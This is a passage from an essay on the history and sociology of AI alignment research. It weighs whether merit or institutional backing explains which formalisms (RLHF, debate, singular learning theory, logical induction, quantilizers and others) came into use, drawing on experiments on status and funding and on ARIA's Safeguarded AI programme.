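| x² + y⁴ | Bowl, flatter in one direction | 3/4 | 1/32 |
| x² | Valley, y makes no difference | 1/2 | 1/10 |

All three models have two parameters, but the flatter ones behave as though they had fewer. λ is half the number of parameters in a classical model and can be far smaller than that in a neural network. To define λ for every shape that can occur, Watanabe used a deep theorem of algebraic geometry about resolving crossings and cusps into smooth pieces.

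His main theorem concerns a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples. Such a learner prefers regions of parameter space where

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n

is small. The loss term grows faster than the other, so the learner's preference can change as data accumulate. Suppose that one solution has a λ of 10, and a rival has a λ of 60 but a loss lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples the rival saves 100 on the first term and pays 460 more on the second, so the simpler solution wins. With 100,000 examples it saves 1,000 and pays 576, and the learner changes over. The switch comes at about 55,000 examples. A network might therefore learn in distinct stages, and two networks that score equally well in tests might have found quite different solutions.

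That possibility interested people in alignment, because tests of behaviour alone cannot show which solution a network has found. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and their colleagues in Melbourne had begun to apply the theory to deep learning by 2020. From 2022 Murfet worked with Jesse Hoogland and others from the alignment community, and in 2023 some of them founded Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies the theory. Also in 2023, a group that included Murfet and Wei published a way to estimate the value of λ around the solution a network has reached. They called this value the local learning coefficient.

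The method starts from the trained weights and moves them in small, noisy steps while a weak pull keeps them nearby. The researcher multiplies the average rise in loss by n / ln n, where n is the number of examples. With a million examples and a rise of 0.001, the estimate is about 72. The estimate is high in a steep bowl, where the loss rises quickly, and low in a valley, where most steps barely raise the loss. The researchers checked the method on simplified networks for which mathematicians had already worked out the exact answer.

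In 2024 Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues tracked the estimate while they trained small language models. It changed in distinct phases, whose boundaries matched changes in what the models could do. The models first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases. After that they formed circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that came after it. Researchers later applied the estimate to single components of a network and watched them specialize.

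These were small models, and the theorem describes a Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Nobody has proved that the two tend toward the same solutions. The estimates also depend on settings such as the size of the noisy steps. No large laboratory is known to rely on the coefficient in training its main models, but singular learning theory has become part of mainstream alignment theory. Levine's survey has a section on which algorithm training selects among the many that fit the data.

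For about two decades Watanabe's theory had the ordinary support of a Japanese university, and Timaeus was small. Large funding arrived only in 2026, through Irving's nonprofit Resolution, which people from Timaeus helped to found. By then researchers had been publishing estimates of the coefficient on trained networks for three years, so the funding cannot have caused those results. Irving's reputation must have helped to raise the money, though.

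### Whether the first two lacked only backing

Defenders of agent foundations argue that only a handful of academics and MIRI's staff have looked for a general theory of reasoning agents, while thousands of people have worked on making deep learning perform better. One foundation long supplied much of the money for alignment, and it preferred research that resembled the rest of machine learning. The defenders add that simple theories in physics and biology also seemed implausible before somebody found them, so a theory may still be found in a field that appears too messy for one. Mathematics is also cheap, since a few salaries would cover several years of work on infra-Bayesianism.

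For logical induction, the record of grants weakens this argument. From 2017 its home institute received more per year from Open Philanthropy than Russell's centre did under its first grant, and could choose how to spend the money. The low cost of mathematics also somewhat weakens the defenders' case, because academics who found the theorem promising could have extended it without a grant, as Oesterheld and his colleagues did.

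Critics reply that the two formalisms gave researchers nothing to measure. They argue that researchers who assume unlimited computing power and never test a prediction cannot tell whether an elegant theory is useful. Even an early contributor to the work on cooperating programs has written that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems companies now build, and that he works on it because he enjoys it.

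Critics of logical induction can cite a theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues, which shows that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its probabilities on a finite number of days. A system could therefore give absurd probabilities for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, so no finite set of observations can show whether a real system is one. By contrast, anyone can estimate the local learning coefficient of a trained network in an afternoon or so and compare it with what the network does.

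The defenders reply that turning a theory into a measurement takes people and money. Watanabe's book came out in 2009 and the estimator for trained networks in 2023, and in between almost nobody in alignment could compute the theory's central quantity. Singular learning theory became measurable because a few people who knew both algebraic geometry and deep learning had time to work on it, and perhaps logical induction only lacked such people.

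*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026) allows a rough check. It replaced the unlimited range of efficient traders with very simple ones, which bet on two or three related claims at a time, and used them to test language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 60%, a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30 and must pay out exactly $1, a certain gain of 15 cents per share. That was about the largest profit in the tests. The models were nearly consistent when the question format stayed the same. The guaranteed profits came from negations and from asking the same thing in different formats.

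Dragonevskiy then trained models to leave the traders no profit. This cut the traders' gains from negations by a factor of about a hundred, but half of the runs produced models whose probabilities were uninformative, since a model that assigns 50% to every statement is perfectly consistent about negations. Adding a training term that rewarded accurate probabilities fixed the problem without reducing performance on other tasks. The results for the largest model call for caution because much of its apparent consistency came from being almost certain about nearly everything.

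This is a single preprint by one author, but it suggests that by 2026 a test in the spirit of logical induction did not need a rich sponsor. It is less clear how much credit the formalism deserves. Dragonevskiy borrows its idea of judging beliefs by what limited traders can win from them, but the measure of inconsistency goes back to statisticians' work in the early 2000s, and these simple traders use none of the machinery of the 2016 proof. Timing also mattered, because no language model was worth questioning in this way in 2016, and MIRI had moved on by the time one was.

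Lack of funding is a more convincing explanation for infra-Bayesianism. Its guarantees concern a finite number of rounds, so in principle researchers could build an agent on its rules, put it in a world that none of its hypotheses fully describes, and compare its losses with those of an ordinary learner. They would first have to find an algorithm that runs in reasonable time, which Kosoy and Appel's theory leaves open. A small team might find one in a few years or find that none exists, but as far as is known nobody has funded an attempt.

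## What experiments have measured about status and funding

Infra-Bayesianism has had no rich sponsor, and we can't observe how it would have fared with one. In other fields, researchers, mostly sociologists and economists, have compared many cases in which quality stayed roughly the same while reputation or money varied. They studied pop songs, engineering documents, biology papers and grant applications.

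### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that the same songs could gain or lose popularity separately in each.

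A song's quality was measured by its share of downloads among visitors who could not see how often others had downloaded it. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in that group, and the hits differed from world to world. If quality alone decided success, each world would have had the same ranking as that group, apart from chance. The gap between popular and unpopular songs and the variation between worlds were both larger in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid.

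Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th when listeners couldn't see download counts, but first in one group that could see them and 40th in another.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a music market with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts showed some participants inverted download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

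An observer who saw only one of the experiment's eight worlds could easily have explained why its hits won, even if different songs won in the others. Explanations of RLHF's success have the same weakness, because we have only one history to study. But listeners lose nothing by following the crowd, and no fact about a song could prove them wrong. A researcher who builds on a false theorem, or an engineer who trains a model with a useless penalty, is likely to find out. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much popularity alone could help a formalism that people have to use.

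### Names hidden from internet engineers

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that well-known scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for equally good work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. One of his examples was a manuscript by Lord Rayleigh, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A committee rejected it when his name was missing, then found merit in it after learning he had written it.

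In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) found the same accident on a large scale at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and the staff announce it by email. Between 2000 and 2003, overloaded staff often replaced some authors' names with "et al.", mostly in the rush before meetings. Whether they did so depended on their workload rather than on who the authors were. Simcoe and Waguespack treated authors as high-status if they had chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a position much like that of a journal editor.

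Their main sample was 3,719 drafts that authors had submitted on their own initiative. Their simplest model gives these chances of publication:

| Authors | All names in the email | Names replaced by "et al." |
|---|---|---|
| No working group chair | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| A working group chair | 15.5% | 3.9% (chair's name hidden) |

Drafts with hidden names did worse whoever wrote them, probably because they arrived in the busiest weeks. The drop was 5 percentage points for drafts with no chair among their authors and 11.6 points for drafts with one. The 6.6-point difference is the estimated effect of a well-known name, and it accounts for two-thirds of the chairs' 10-point advantage. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters.

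This is a large effect for such a weak intervention, since anyone who opened the draft could read all the names on its first page. But the staff hid a chair's name on only 127 drafts. About five of those (3.9%) were published, whereas about 13 would have been if hiding a chair's name had reduced the chance of publication no more than hiding anyone else's. The main estimate therefore depends on about eight documents. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for how many standards documents the authors had already published, it no longer mattered whether a hidden name was a chair's, but the hidden authors' publication records did matter. Readers may have used names as a rough guide to past work.

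Drafts that openly came from a chair were mentioned on more mailing lists. Hiding names made no difference for 1,326 other drafts, most of which the working groups had in effect commissioned. These drafts had a 47% chance of publication, compared with 7% for the others, and engineers had reason to read them whoever wrote them. Names seem to have mattered mainly by influencing which drafts people read at all. A new alignment formalism is in a similar position to the uncommissioned drafts, because it competes with many others for a handful of qualified readers.

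### Old papers after a new honour

A prestigious appointment may make readers think better of a scientist's work that they would otherwise have ignored, and the money and students that come with the post may improve the work itself. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) isolated the first effect by counting citations to papers that biologists had published before they became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder. Because those papers were already published, the appointment could change their reputation but not their content.

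The study followed 424 investigators appointed between 1984 and 2003. For each paper they had published before their appointment, it looked for a matching paper by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but had not been appointed. The match had to come from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and almost the same number of citations up to the appointment. This produced 3,636 pairs.

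According to MIT News, the version published in 2014 found that an appointment raised citations by 12%. Most of the gain went to papers published in the year before the appointment. Over the next ten years, those papers received 24 more citations than their twins, which averaged 68, a gain of about 35%. That moved a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Papers that were two or more years old when the appointment was made gained little or nothing. The boost was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on newer topics and for younger scientists, all cases where readers had less other information to judge by.

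Azoulay and his co-authors also tried a cruder method, matching scientists by their past record and comparing papers written after the appointment. The investigators' papers received about ten more citations, but requiring both papers to come from the same journal shrank that gap by more than a third. Much of an apparent status effect can therefore be a difference in quality that the first comparison missed.

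The matching limits the study, because only about half of the eligible papers had a twin. Everyone in the study had also won a competitive award, so the comparison is between eminent researchers and slightly more eminent ones. The difference in status between a DeepMind paper and a forum post by an unknown author is much larger, and the effect there may be larger too.

### Just above and just below the funding line

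Merton also wrote about the "41st chair". The French Academy has 40 seats, so it has always left out people who were about as good as some of its members. Every year, funders likewise reject many applicants who are about as good as some of those they fund. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied people who applied for a €250,000 Dutch grant soon after their doctorates. Reviewers scored the applications, and the funder funded everyone above a fixed line. Applicants ranked one or two places above the line should be almost identical to those one or two places below it, except that they got the money.

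Of the researchers who narrowly won the first grant, 26% later won the next in the series, a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. After eight years, the winners had collected about €180,000 more from four major competitions, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% compared with 19%). But Bol and his co-authors found no difference between the two groups in publications or citations that the first grant could explain.

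Some of the gap arose because losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Only 40% of them did, compared with 59% of winners. Among those who applied, 25% of losers and 44% of winners succeeded. If winners who applied had succeeded only as often as losers, about 15% of all winners would have won the mid-career grant. If winners had applied only as often as losers, about 18% would have. So the difference in applications explains between a third and a half of the 16-point gap.

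The Dutch result comes from one national scheme, and a later test found a much smaller effect. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) examined 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of those who had won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who had not. Near the funding line the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Prior funding raised the chance that someone would apply again, but reviewers did not give previously funded applicants higher scores. The preprint has not been revised since its reviews, but its sample is broad enough that the Dutch figure looks like an upper estimate.

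*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) seems to contradict the Matthew effect. It compared American scientists who narrowly missed an early grant with those who narrowly won one, and found that the losers who kept going later wrote papers with more impact than the winners did. Failure may have made them better. Traag and colleagues reconsidered the finding and think it more likely that only the strongest losers applied again. The same selection can affect formalisms. Those that people kept developing without funding may look impressive because weaker unfunded ones disappeared, so their quality is poor evidence that a lack of funding does no harm.

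### Reviewers and committees in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have run their own experiments on peer review. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin studied a selective conference on web search and data mining. Four committee members reviewed each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and employers.

Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors (1.63 times the odds), from top universities (1.58 times) and from top companies (2.10 times). A paper with a 20% chance of recommendation from a reviewer who did not know its source would have a 29%, 28% or 34% chance, respectively, from one who did. The company effect is the largest, and it is the most relevant to how a large laboratory's name affects an idea's reception.

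Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later showed that the statistical test Tomkins and his colleagues used can produce false evidence of bias, for example when reviewers' scores measure quality with error. The Tomkins experiment also covered a single conference and ended with the reviewers' recommendations, so it cannot show whether a favoured paper later had any influence.

Other experiments measured how much chance affects acceptance. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, where the first paper on assistance games later appeared, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 26% of these papers. Each accepted a little under a quarter, so they would have disagreed on about 35% if they had picked at random. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with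 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process ran again.

Neither experiment varied the authors' status, so they give no direct evidence about sponsors. They do show that acceptance at a leading conference is weak evidence of merit. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, followed up the submissions seven years later and found that reviewers' scores predicted citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. The reviewers could recognise weak papers but could not tell which of the good ones would matter, which is close to the pattern in the song experiment.

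The evidence on industry money and citations is only correlational. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-funded AI papers have higher citation impact, greater insularity, and larger recency bias*, compared papers from ten leading AI conferences. Among those published between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. But companies choose which work to fund and have more computing power and engineers than most universities, so the comparison confounds merit with backing. When Azoulay and his co-authors controlled only for the journal, more than a third of an apparent status effect disappeared. Nobody knows how much of the industry lead would remain if the papers compared were matched as closely as theirs.

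### How far the results apply to formalisms

The studies differ in what they varied and in how long they followed the effect.

| Setting | What varied | Size of the effect | How long researchers followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs (Salganik and colleagues) | Visible download counts | Decisive for middling songs, weak for the best and worst | The life of the website experiment |
| Internet drafts (Simcoe and Waguespack) | A well-known name in an email | 6.6 points, where an ordinary draft had a 5.5% chance | Until publication or expiry |
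| Biology papers (Azoulay and colleagues) | A later appointment | 12% more citations, about 35% for the newest papers | Ten years, with the yearly gain fading after the first |
| Dutch grants (Bol and colleagues) | An early grant | 26% rather than 10% win the next one | Eight years, with the gap still growing |
| Fourteen grant programmes (Traag and colleagues) | An early grant | 20% rather than 18% near the line | Until a later grant |
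| Conference reviews (Tomkins and colleagues) | Visible names and employers | Odds 1.6 to 2.1 times as high | One decision |

In these studies, status had its largest effects where people had to choose quickly among many things of uncertain quality, and almost none where they had already decided to look closely. A new formalism usually faces the first kind of choice, because few people can judge a proof about idealized agents and most rely on a colleague's recommendation when deciding whether to read one. A famous sponsor could therefore make a large difference to whether anyone tries a formalism. That difference should shrink once engineers use the formalism and can measure what it does, so the studies give more reason to suspect that status influenced which formalisms are graded "under study" than which are graded "in use".

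Money seems to work differently from reputation. The citation gain from an appointment faded, but the Dutch grant winners' lead kept growing, partly because winners kept applying more often than losers. If the same is true of formalisms, a sponsor may help by keeping someone working on an idea as well as by persuading others that it is good. But a grant brings both money and honour, and Bol and colleagues could not separate their effects.

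None of these studies measured whether a theory is still in use ten years later. Azoulay and his co-authors came closest to that time span, but they counted citations, which often reflect little influence. Teplitskiy (2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 authors described 17,154 of the references in their papers, and 54% of those references had little or no influence on them. So a dormant formalism could keep collecting citations for years, as safe interruptibility has.

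The designs also hold quality constant, which works for a song or a published paper because neither improves when more people like it. Formalisms, however, change as people work on them. Debate has different theorems in 2026 than it had in 2018, partly because sponsors paid for the later ones, so holding its quality constant would remove one of the main effects of backing. Each study also compared cases from the same period, when the same technology was available to all of them, so it could not detect anything like the hardware lottery.

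A direct test would need many pairs of formalisms that began with equal merit, one with a sponsor and one without. Suppose that 50% of sponsored formalisms survive for ten years and 30% of the others do. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 93 formalisms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alignment research has probably not produced enough formalisms to match this way, and matching them would require judging their merit before any became well known.

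## The cases compared

The case histories cover eleven formalisms. That is too few to estimate how often merit or backing decides whether a formalism survives, but enough to show where the two explanations predict different outcomes and how much the conclusion depends on a few debatable judgements.

In the table, a formalism is correct if its theorems or derivations hold under their own assumptions. It is cheap if a university group could apply it to a useful problem, and measurable if someone can compute its quantities on the kind of models developers train. Backing is strong if a large laboratory, or grants of several million dollars, supported the people developing the formalism before it reached its present grade. An asterisk marks a coding that a fair critic would change.

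| Formalism | Year | Correct | Cheap | Measurable | Backing | When what it needed existed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards learned from comparisons (RLHF) | 2011 | yes | yes | yes | strong from 2017 | 2017 to 2019 | in use |
| KL penalty | 2016 | yes | yes | yes | strong | at once | in use |
| Direct preference optimization | 2023 | yes | yes | yes | weak* | at once | in use |
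| Debate | 2018 | yes | partly | partly | strong | not yet, for long debates | under study |
| Assistance games | 2016 | yes | no | partly | strong | about 2022 | under study |
| Causal influence diagrams | 2019 | yes | yes | partly | strong | at once | under study |
| Singular learning theory | 2009 | yes | yes | yes | weak until 2026 | during the 2010s | under study |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | yes | no | no | weak* | at once | under study |
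| Logical induction | 2016 | yes | no | no | strong* | some years later | under study* |
| Quantilizers | 2015 | yes | partly* | partly | weak | at once | dormant |
| Safe interruptibility | 2016 | yes | yes | partly | strong* | at once | dormant |

A critic could call the backing of direct preference optimization strong, because the Stanford group built on an objective that rich laboratories had already made standard. The grades for logical induction need two qualifications. Open Philanthropy gave millions to MIRI, but MIRI spent most of its effort on other work, and new results are so rare that "dormant" would be a defensible grade. Safe interruptibility had DeepMind's name behind it but only about one main paper's worth of its staff time. Quantilizers are easy to use if drawing ten answers and keeping the best is good enough.

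The timing column does little to separate the formalisms in use from the rest. Six had what they needed when they appeared, and two of those are in use. The other five came too early, and one of those is in use. Timing seems to explain when a formalism could come into use better than it explains which ones did.

### Headcounts and abandoned agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time researchers working on many of the field's agendas, but only some of its headings match a formalism in the table.

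| Heading in the review | Formalism | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | RLHF, KL penalty, direct preference optimization | more than 500 |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | Singular learning theory | 10–50 |
| Mild optimisation | Quantilizers | 10–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Some of the UK institute's work on debate | 5–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | Infra-Bayesianism | 3 |

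The review has no estimate for debate itself, assistance games or agent foundations, the heading closest to logical induction. Its team spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and says it has no specialist knowledge of most of the subjects. It did not collate funding figures, so the headcounts can't be compared with funding. The same person can appear under several headings. After publication, AE Studio, one of the groups listed, objected that three outputs under its name had invented titles.

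The entry for mild optimisation shows how unreliable such a figure can be. It lists four outputs, none of them a paper on quantilizers. Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote three, and the fourth is a Google DeepMind paper also listed under two other headings. These outputs are little evidence of ten full-time people, let alone 50.

Even accurate headcounts would be a poor measure of backing. Companies employ hundreds of people to adjust models after pretraining because their products depend on it, so the largest number in the list mostly reflects RLHF's success. The smallest number is more useful. Arb Research names four funders for the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda, including Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies. Infra-Bayesianism has more prestigious support than its size suggests, which is why it has an asterisk.

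The review also has a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. Its two entries are about half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, including its work on a model design called JEPA, and an agenda called Science of Evals. Neither is a formalism, so the graveyard adds no failures to the table. This is unsurprising, because an agenda needs people and outputs to get a heading, and a definition that appears in one paper and attracts no followers never gets one.

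Headings that have disappeared from the review are a better place to look for formalisms that went dormant without a sponsor, which the table badly lacks. In 2024 the review had headings for question-answer counterfactual intervals, a scheme for defining an AI's goal by how a person would have answered a different question, and for boundaries, an attempt to formalize the causal separation between an agent and its surroundings. Neither had its own heading in 2025, and both may be formalisms of this kind. But the heading for causal incentives vanished in the same year, although the review lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams. According to the review's *Methodology*, the team split and merged many headings, and leaving out a paper or a researcher is "not strong negative evidence" about their relevance. Only a separate check on each vanished heading can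 show whether the formalism died or was renamed.

### What each comparison favours

Comparing the years before and after a sponsor arrived favours timing as the explanation for the survival of learned rewards, since progress followed new deep-learning tools and then stronger language models. Institutional backing probably determined when and where that progress happened. The same comparison favours merit for singular learning theory, because the measurements on trained networks came before the large grant.

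The KL penalty had stronger institutional backing than the quantilizer, but it fared better mostly because it was easier to train with. This supports merit as the explanation, though only in the narrow sense of convenience. Backing explains only why the quantilizer was tested so little.

Safe interruptibility and causal influence diagrams were both developed at DeepMind, but the diagrams are more general, which favours merit as the explanation for the diagrams' survival. The published record does not rule out the alternative, that they survived because DeepMind had already put years of staff time into them.

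Assistance games, debate and logical induction all had money or famous advocates, but no developer is known to train its main models with any of them. This is evidence against backing as the reason formalisms come into use. The same three are the best evidence that backing keeps formalisms under study, the lower grade of survival, because people still study them although each is hard or impossible to apply at scale. Infra-Bayesianism weakens that evidence, because it is just as hard to apply and a staff of three still works on it. Direct preference optimization is the only formalism that came into use from a weakly backed group, and it supports merit only if one accepts that its backing was weak.

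Researchers independently rediscovered both learning from comparisons, which is in use, and quantilization, which is dormant, so rediscovery does not help decide between the explanations.

### Safeguarded AI, where the money came first

In the cases so far, the mathematics came first and funding sometimes followed. With the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the funding came first. ARIA backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, partly to create the general formal language at the programme's centre.

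In Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, a guarantee has three parts: a formal model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate that the system meets the specification. A specification might cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. For a controller that halves a tank's deviation from its target temperature at every step, the square of the deviation can serve as a simple certificate. It falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so a tank that starts within 2 degrees of the target stays within 2 degrees. Engineers call a quantity that can only fall in this way a Lyapunov function. Finding one may be very hard when the controller is a neural network, but checking a proposed one is much easier, so an untrusted AI system can do the searching.

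The original thesis of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, from early 2024, had a political aim as well as a technical one. The programme would show that AI could be profitable in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". An earlier version of the programme's web page gave the goal as "the safety standards we need for transformational AI".

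In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA abandoned its search for a team to develop specialized AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had expected to choose no team, because general models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for this work, about 30% of the budget, went to the programme's open-source tools for modelling and proof.

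ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said that advances in frontier models had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, which was that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. In the new thesis, Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and makes society's resilience to AI the main goal. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

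Timing hurt this programme in an unusual way, since the models became capable too soon for the plan. Institutional backing kept a group of researchers working after two of the founding assumptions had failed, and let them choose a new purpose, but it could not produce the international agreement that the first purpose required. Work on the mathematics continues although the proposal it was meant to serve has largely lapsed, so whether the formalism survived depends on which of these one counts. The formalism's merit will be unknown until the tools have verified something large, so the calculation below leaves it out.

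### The odds between merit and backing

Suppose that merit and backing start with even odds, and that whichever explanation is true predicts a formalism's fate correctly with probability 0.8. A case on which both make the same prediction cannot favour either. When they disagree, the outcome is 0.8/0.2, or 4, times as likely under the explanation that predicted it. If one explanation is right in three such cases and the other in two, the odds are 4³/4², or 4 to 1, in favour of the first. If a critic recodes one of the three so that it counts for the other side, the odds reverse to 1 to 4.

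The merit rule predicts that a formalism is in use if it has three "yes" entries in the table, and the backing rule predicts that it is in use if it has strong backing. The rules disagree on seven of the eleven formalisms. The merit rule is right about direct preference optimization, debate, assistance games, causal influence diagrams, logical induction and safe interruptibility, and the backing rule is right about singular learning theory. The net five cases for merit give 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, in its favour.

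If survival means being either in use or under study, a lower bar for merit is reasonable, say two entries of "yes". Merit and backing then predict different outcomes for only five formalisms. Direct preference optimization and singular learning theory favour merit, while debate, assistance games and logical induction favour backing. That three-to-two split gives odds of 4 to 1 for backing.

| Question and coding | Cases for merit | Cases for backing | Odds, merit to backing |
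|---|---|---|---|
| In use, as coded | 6 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| In use, with the asterisked changes that hurt merit most | 3 | 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Survives, as coded | 2 | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Survives, with logical induction graded dormant | 3 | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Survives, with the asterisked changes that hurt merit most | 1 | 6 | 1 to 1,024 |

Merit remains the leading explanation for which formalisms people use, even if we accept all of the critic's arguments. For survival, regrading logical induction alone reverses the result, and other defensible changes multiply the odds in favor of institutional backing by 256. The experiments on status fit this pattern, since names mattered most where people could not easily test what they were choosing.

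The odds depend heavily on the assumed probability of 0.8. If the true explanation predicts correctly with a probability of only 0.6, each disagreement contributes a factor of 1.5, and the odds are about 7.6 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the cases are independent. Weak language models probably kept both debate and assistance games out of use, and if so, those two cases are closer to one piece of evidence.

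The sum for use also compares merit with backing alone, an explanation that few people would defend. Another explanation is that a formalism comes into use only if it has both three entries of "yes" and strong backing, as in the world where both were necessary in the invented example of 20 formalisms. This joint explanation is right about ten of the eleven formalisms and wrong about direct preference optimization. Merit alone is also right about ten and wrong about singular learning theory, so the odds between the two explanations are even. If a critic recodes the backing of direct preference optimization as strong, the joint explanation is right about all eleven and leads by 4 to 1. The table gives good grounds for rejecting the idea that sponsors can push any formalism into use, but almost none for deciding whether a good formalism can come into use without them.

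### Remembered cases, hindsight and the date

Neither merit nor backing comes near a success rate of 0.8 in predicting survival. Merit predicts the outcome correctly for six of the eleven formalisms and backing for seven. Predicting that all eleven survived would be correct for nine, because the table consists of formalisms that people remember, and people remember the ones that lasted. Every entry in the "Correct" column is "yes" for the same reason. Formalisms that turned out to be wrong have left few traces, so the table cannot show how often an error prevents survival.

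This selection can hide a large effect of backing. In the table, six of the seven strongly backed formalisms survive, as do three of the four weakly backed ones, so backing looks almost irrelevant. But if another 26 weakly backed formalisms have gone dormant and been forgotten, only three of 30 in that group survive. Nobody knows how many are missing. Someone could find out by listing every formal definition, famous or not, in, for example, the alignment papers and forum posts of 2016 and tracing what happened to each.

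Hindsight also distorts the merit columns. A table made before 2017, when many researchers still thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, would have had "no" under "Cheap" for RLHF, and merit would not have predicted its success. That one change lowers the odds on use from 1,024:1 to 256:1.

Adding a column for fertility, meaning how far a formalism gives other researchers new problems to solve, would be a mistake. The easiest way to recognise a fertile formalism is to notice that people kept publishing on it, which is also how a formalism earns the grade "under study". Debate, assistance games, infra-Bayesianism and causal influence diagrams all gave researchers new problems, while quantilizers and safe interruptibility gave them few. If merit were defined as fertility, it would match the survival of all eleven formalisms, and the odds would change from 4 to 1 for backing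 to 256 to 1 for merit. Fertility is a real trait with some early signs, such as the open assumptions in the first debate theorem. But a fair test would need someone to rate it from the original papers without knowing what came later, and it may be impossible to find a qualified judge who doesn't know.

The grades depend on when they are given. In 2016 learned rewards had no large sponsor and no practical use, and an observer would have graded them the same as several formalisms that have since faded. If a large developer begins to train its main models against simulated users with hidden goals, assistance games will come into use, and the case will count as evidence for institutional backing instead of merit. The odds on use would then be 64 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, although the mathematics and the 2016 grants would be the same.
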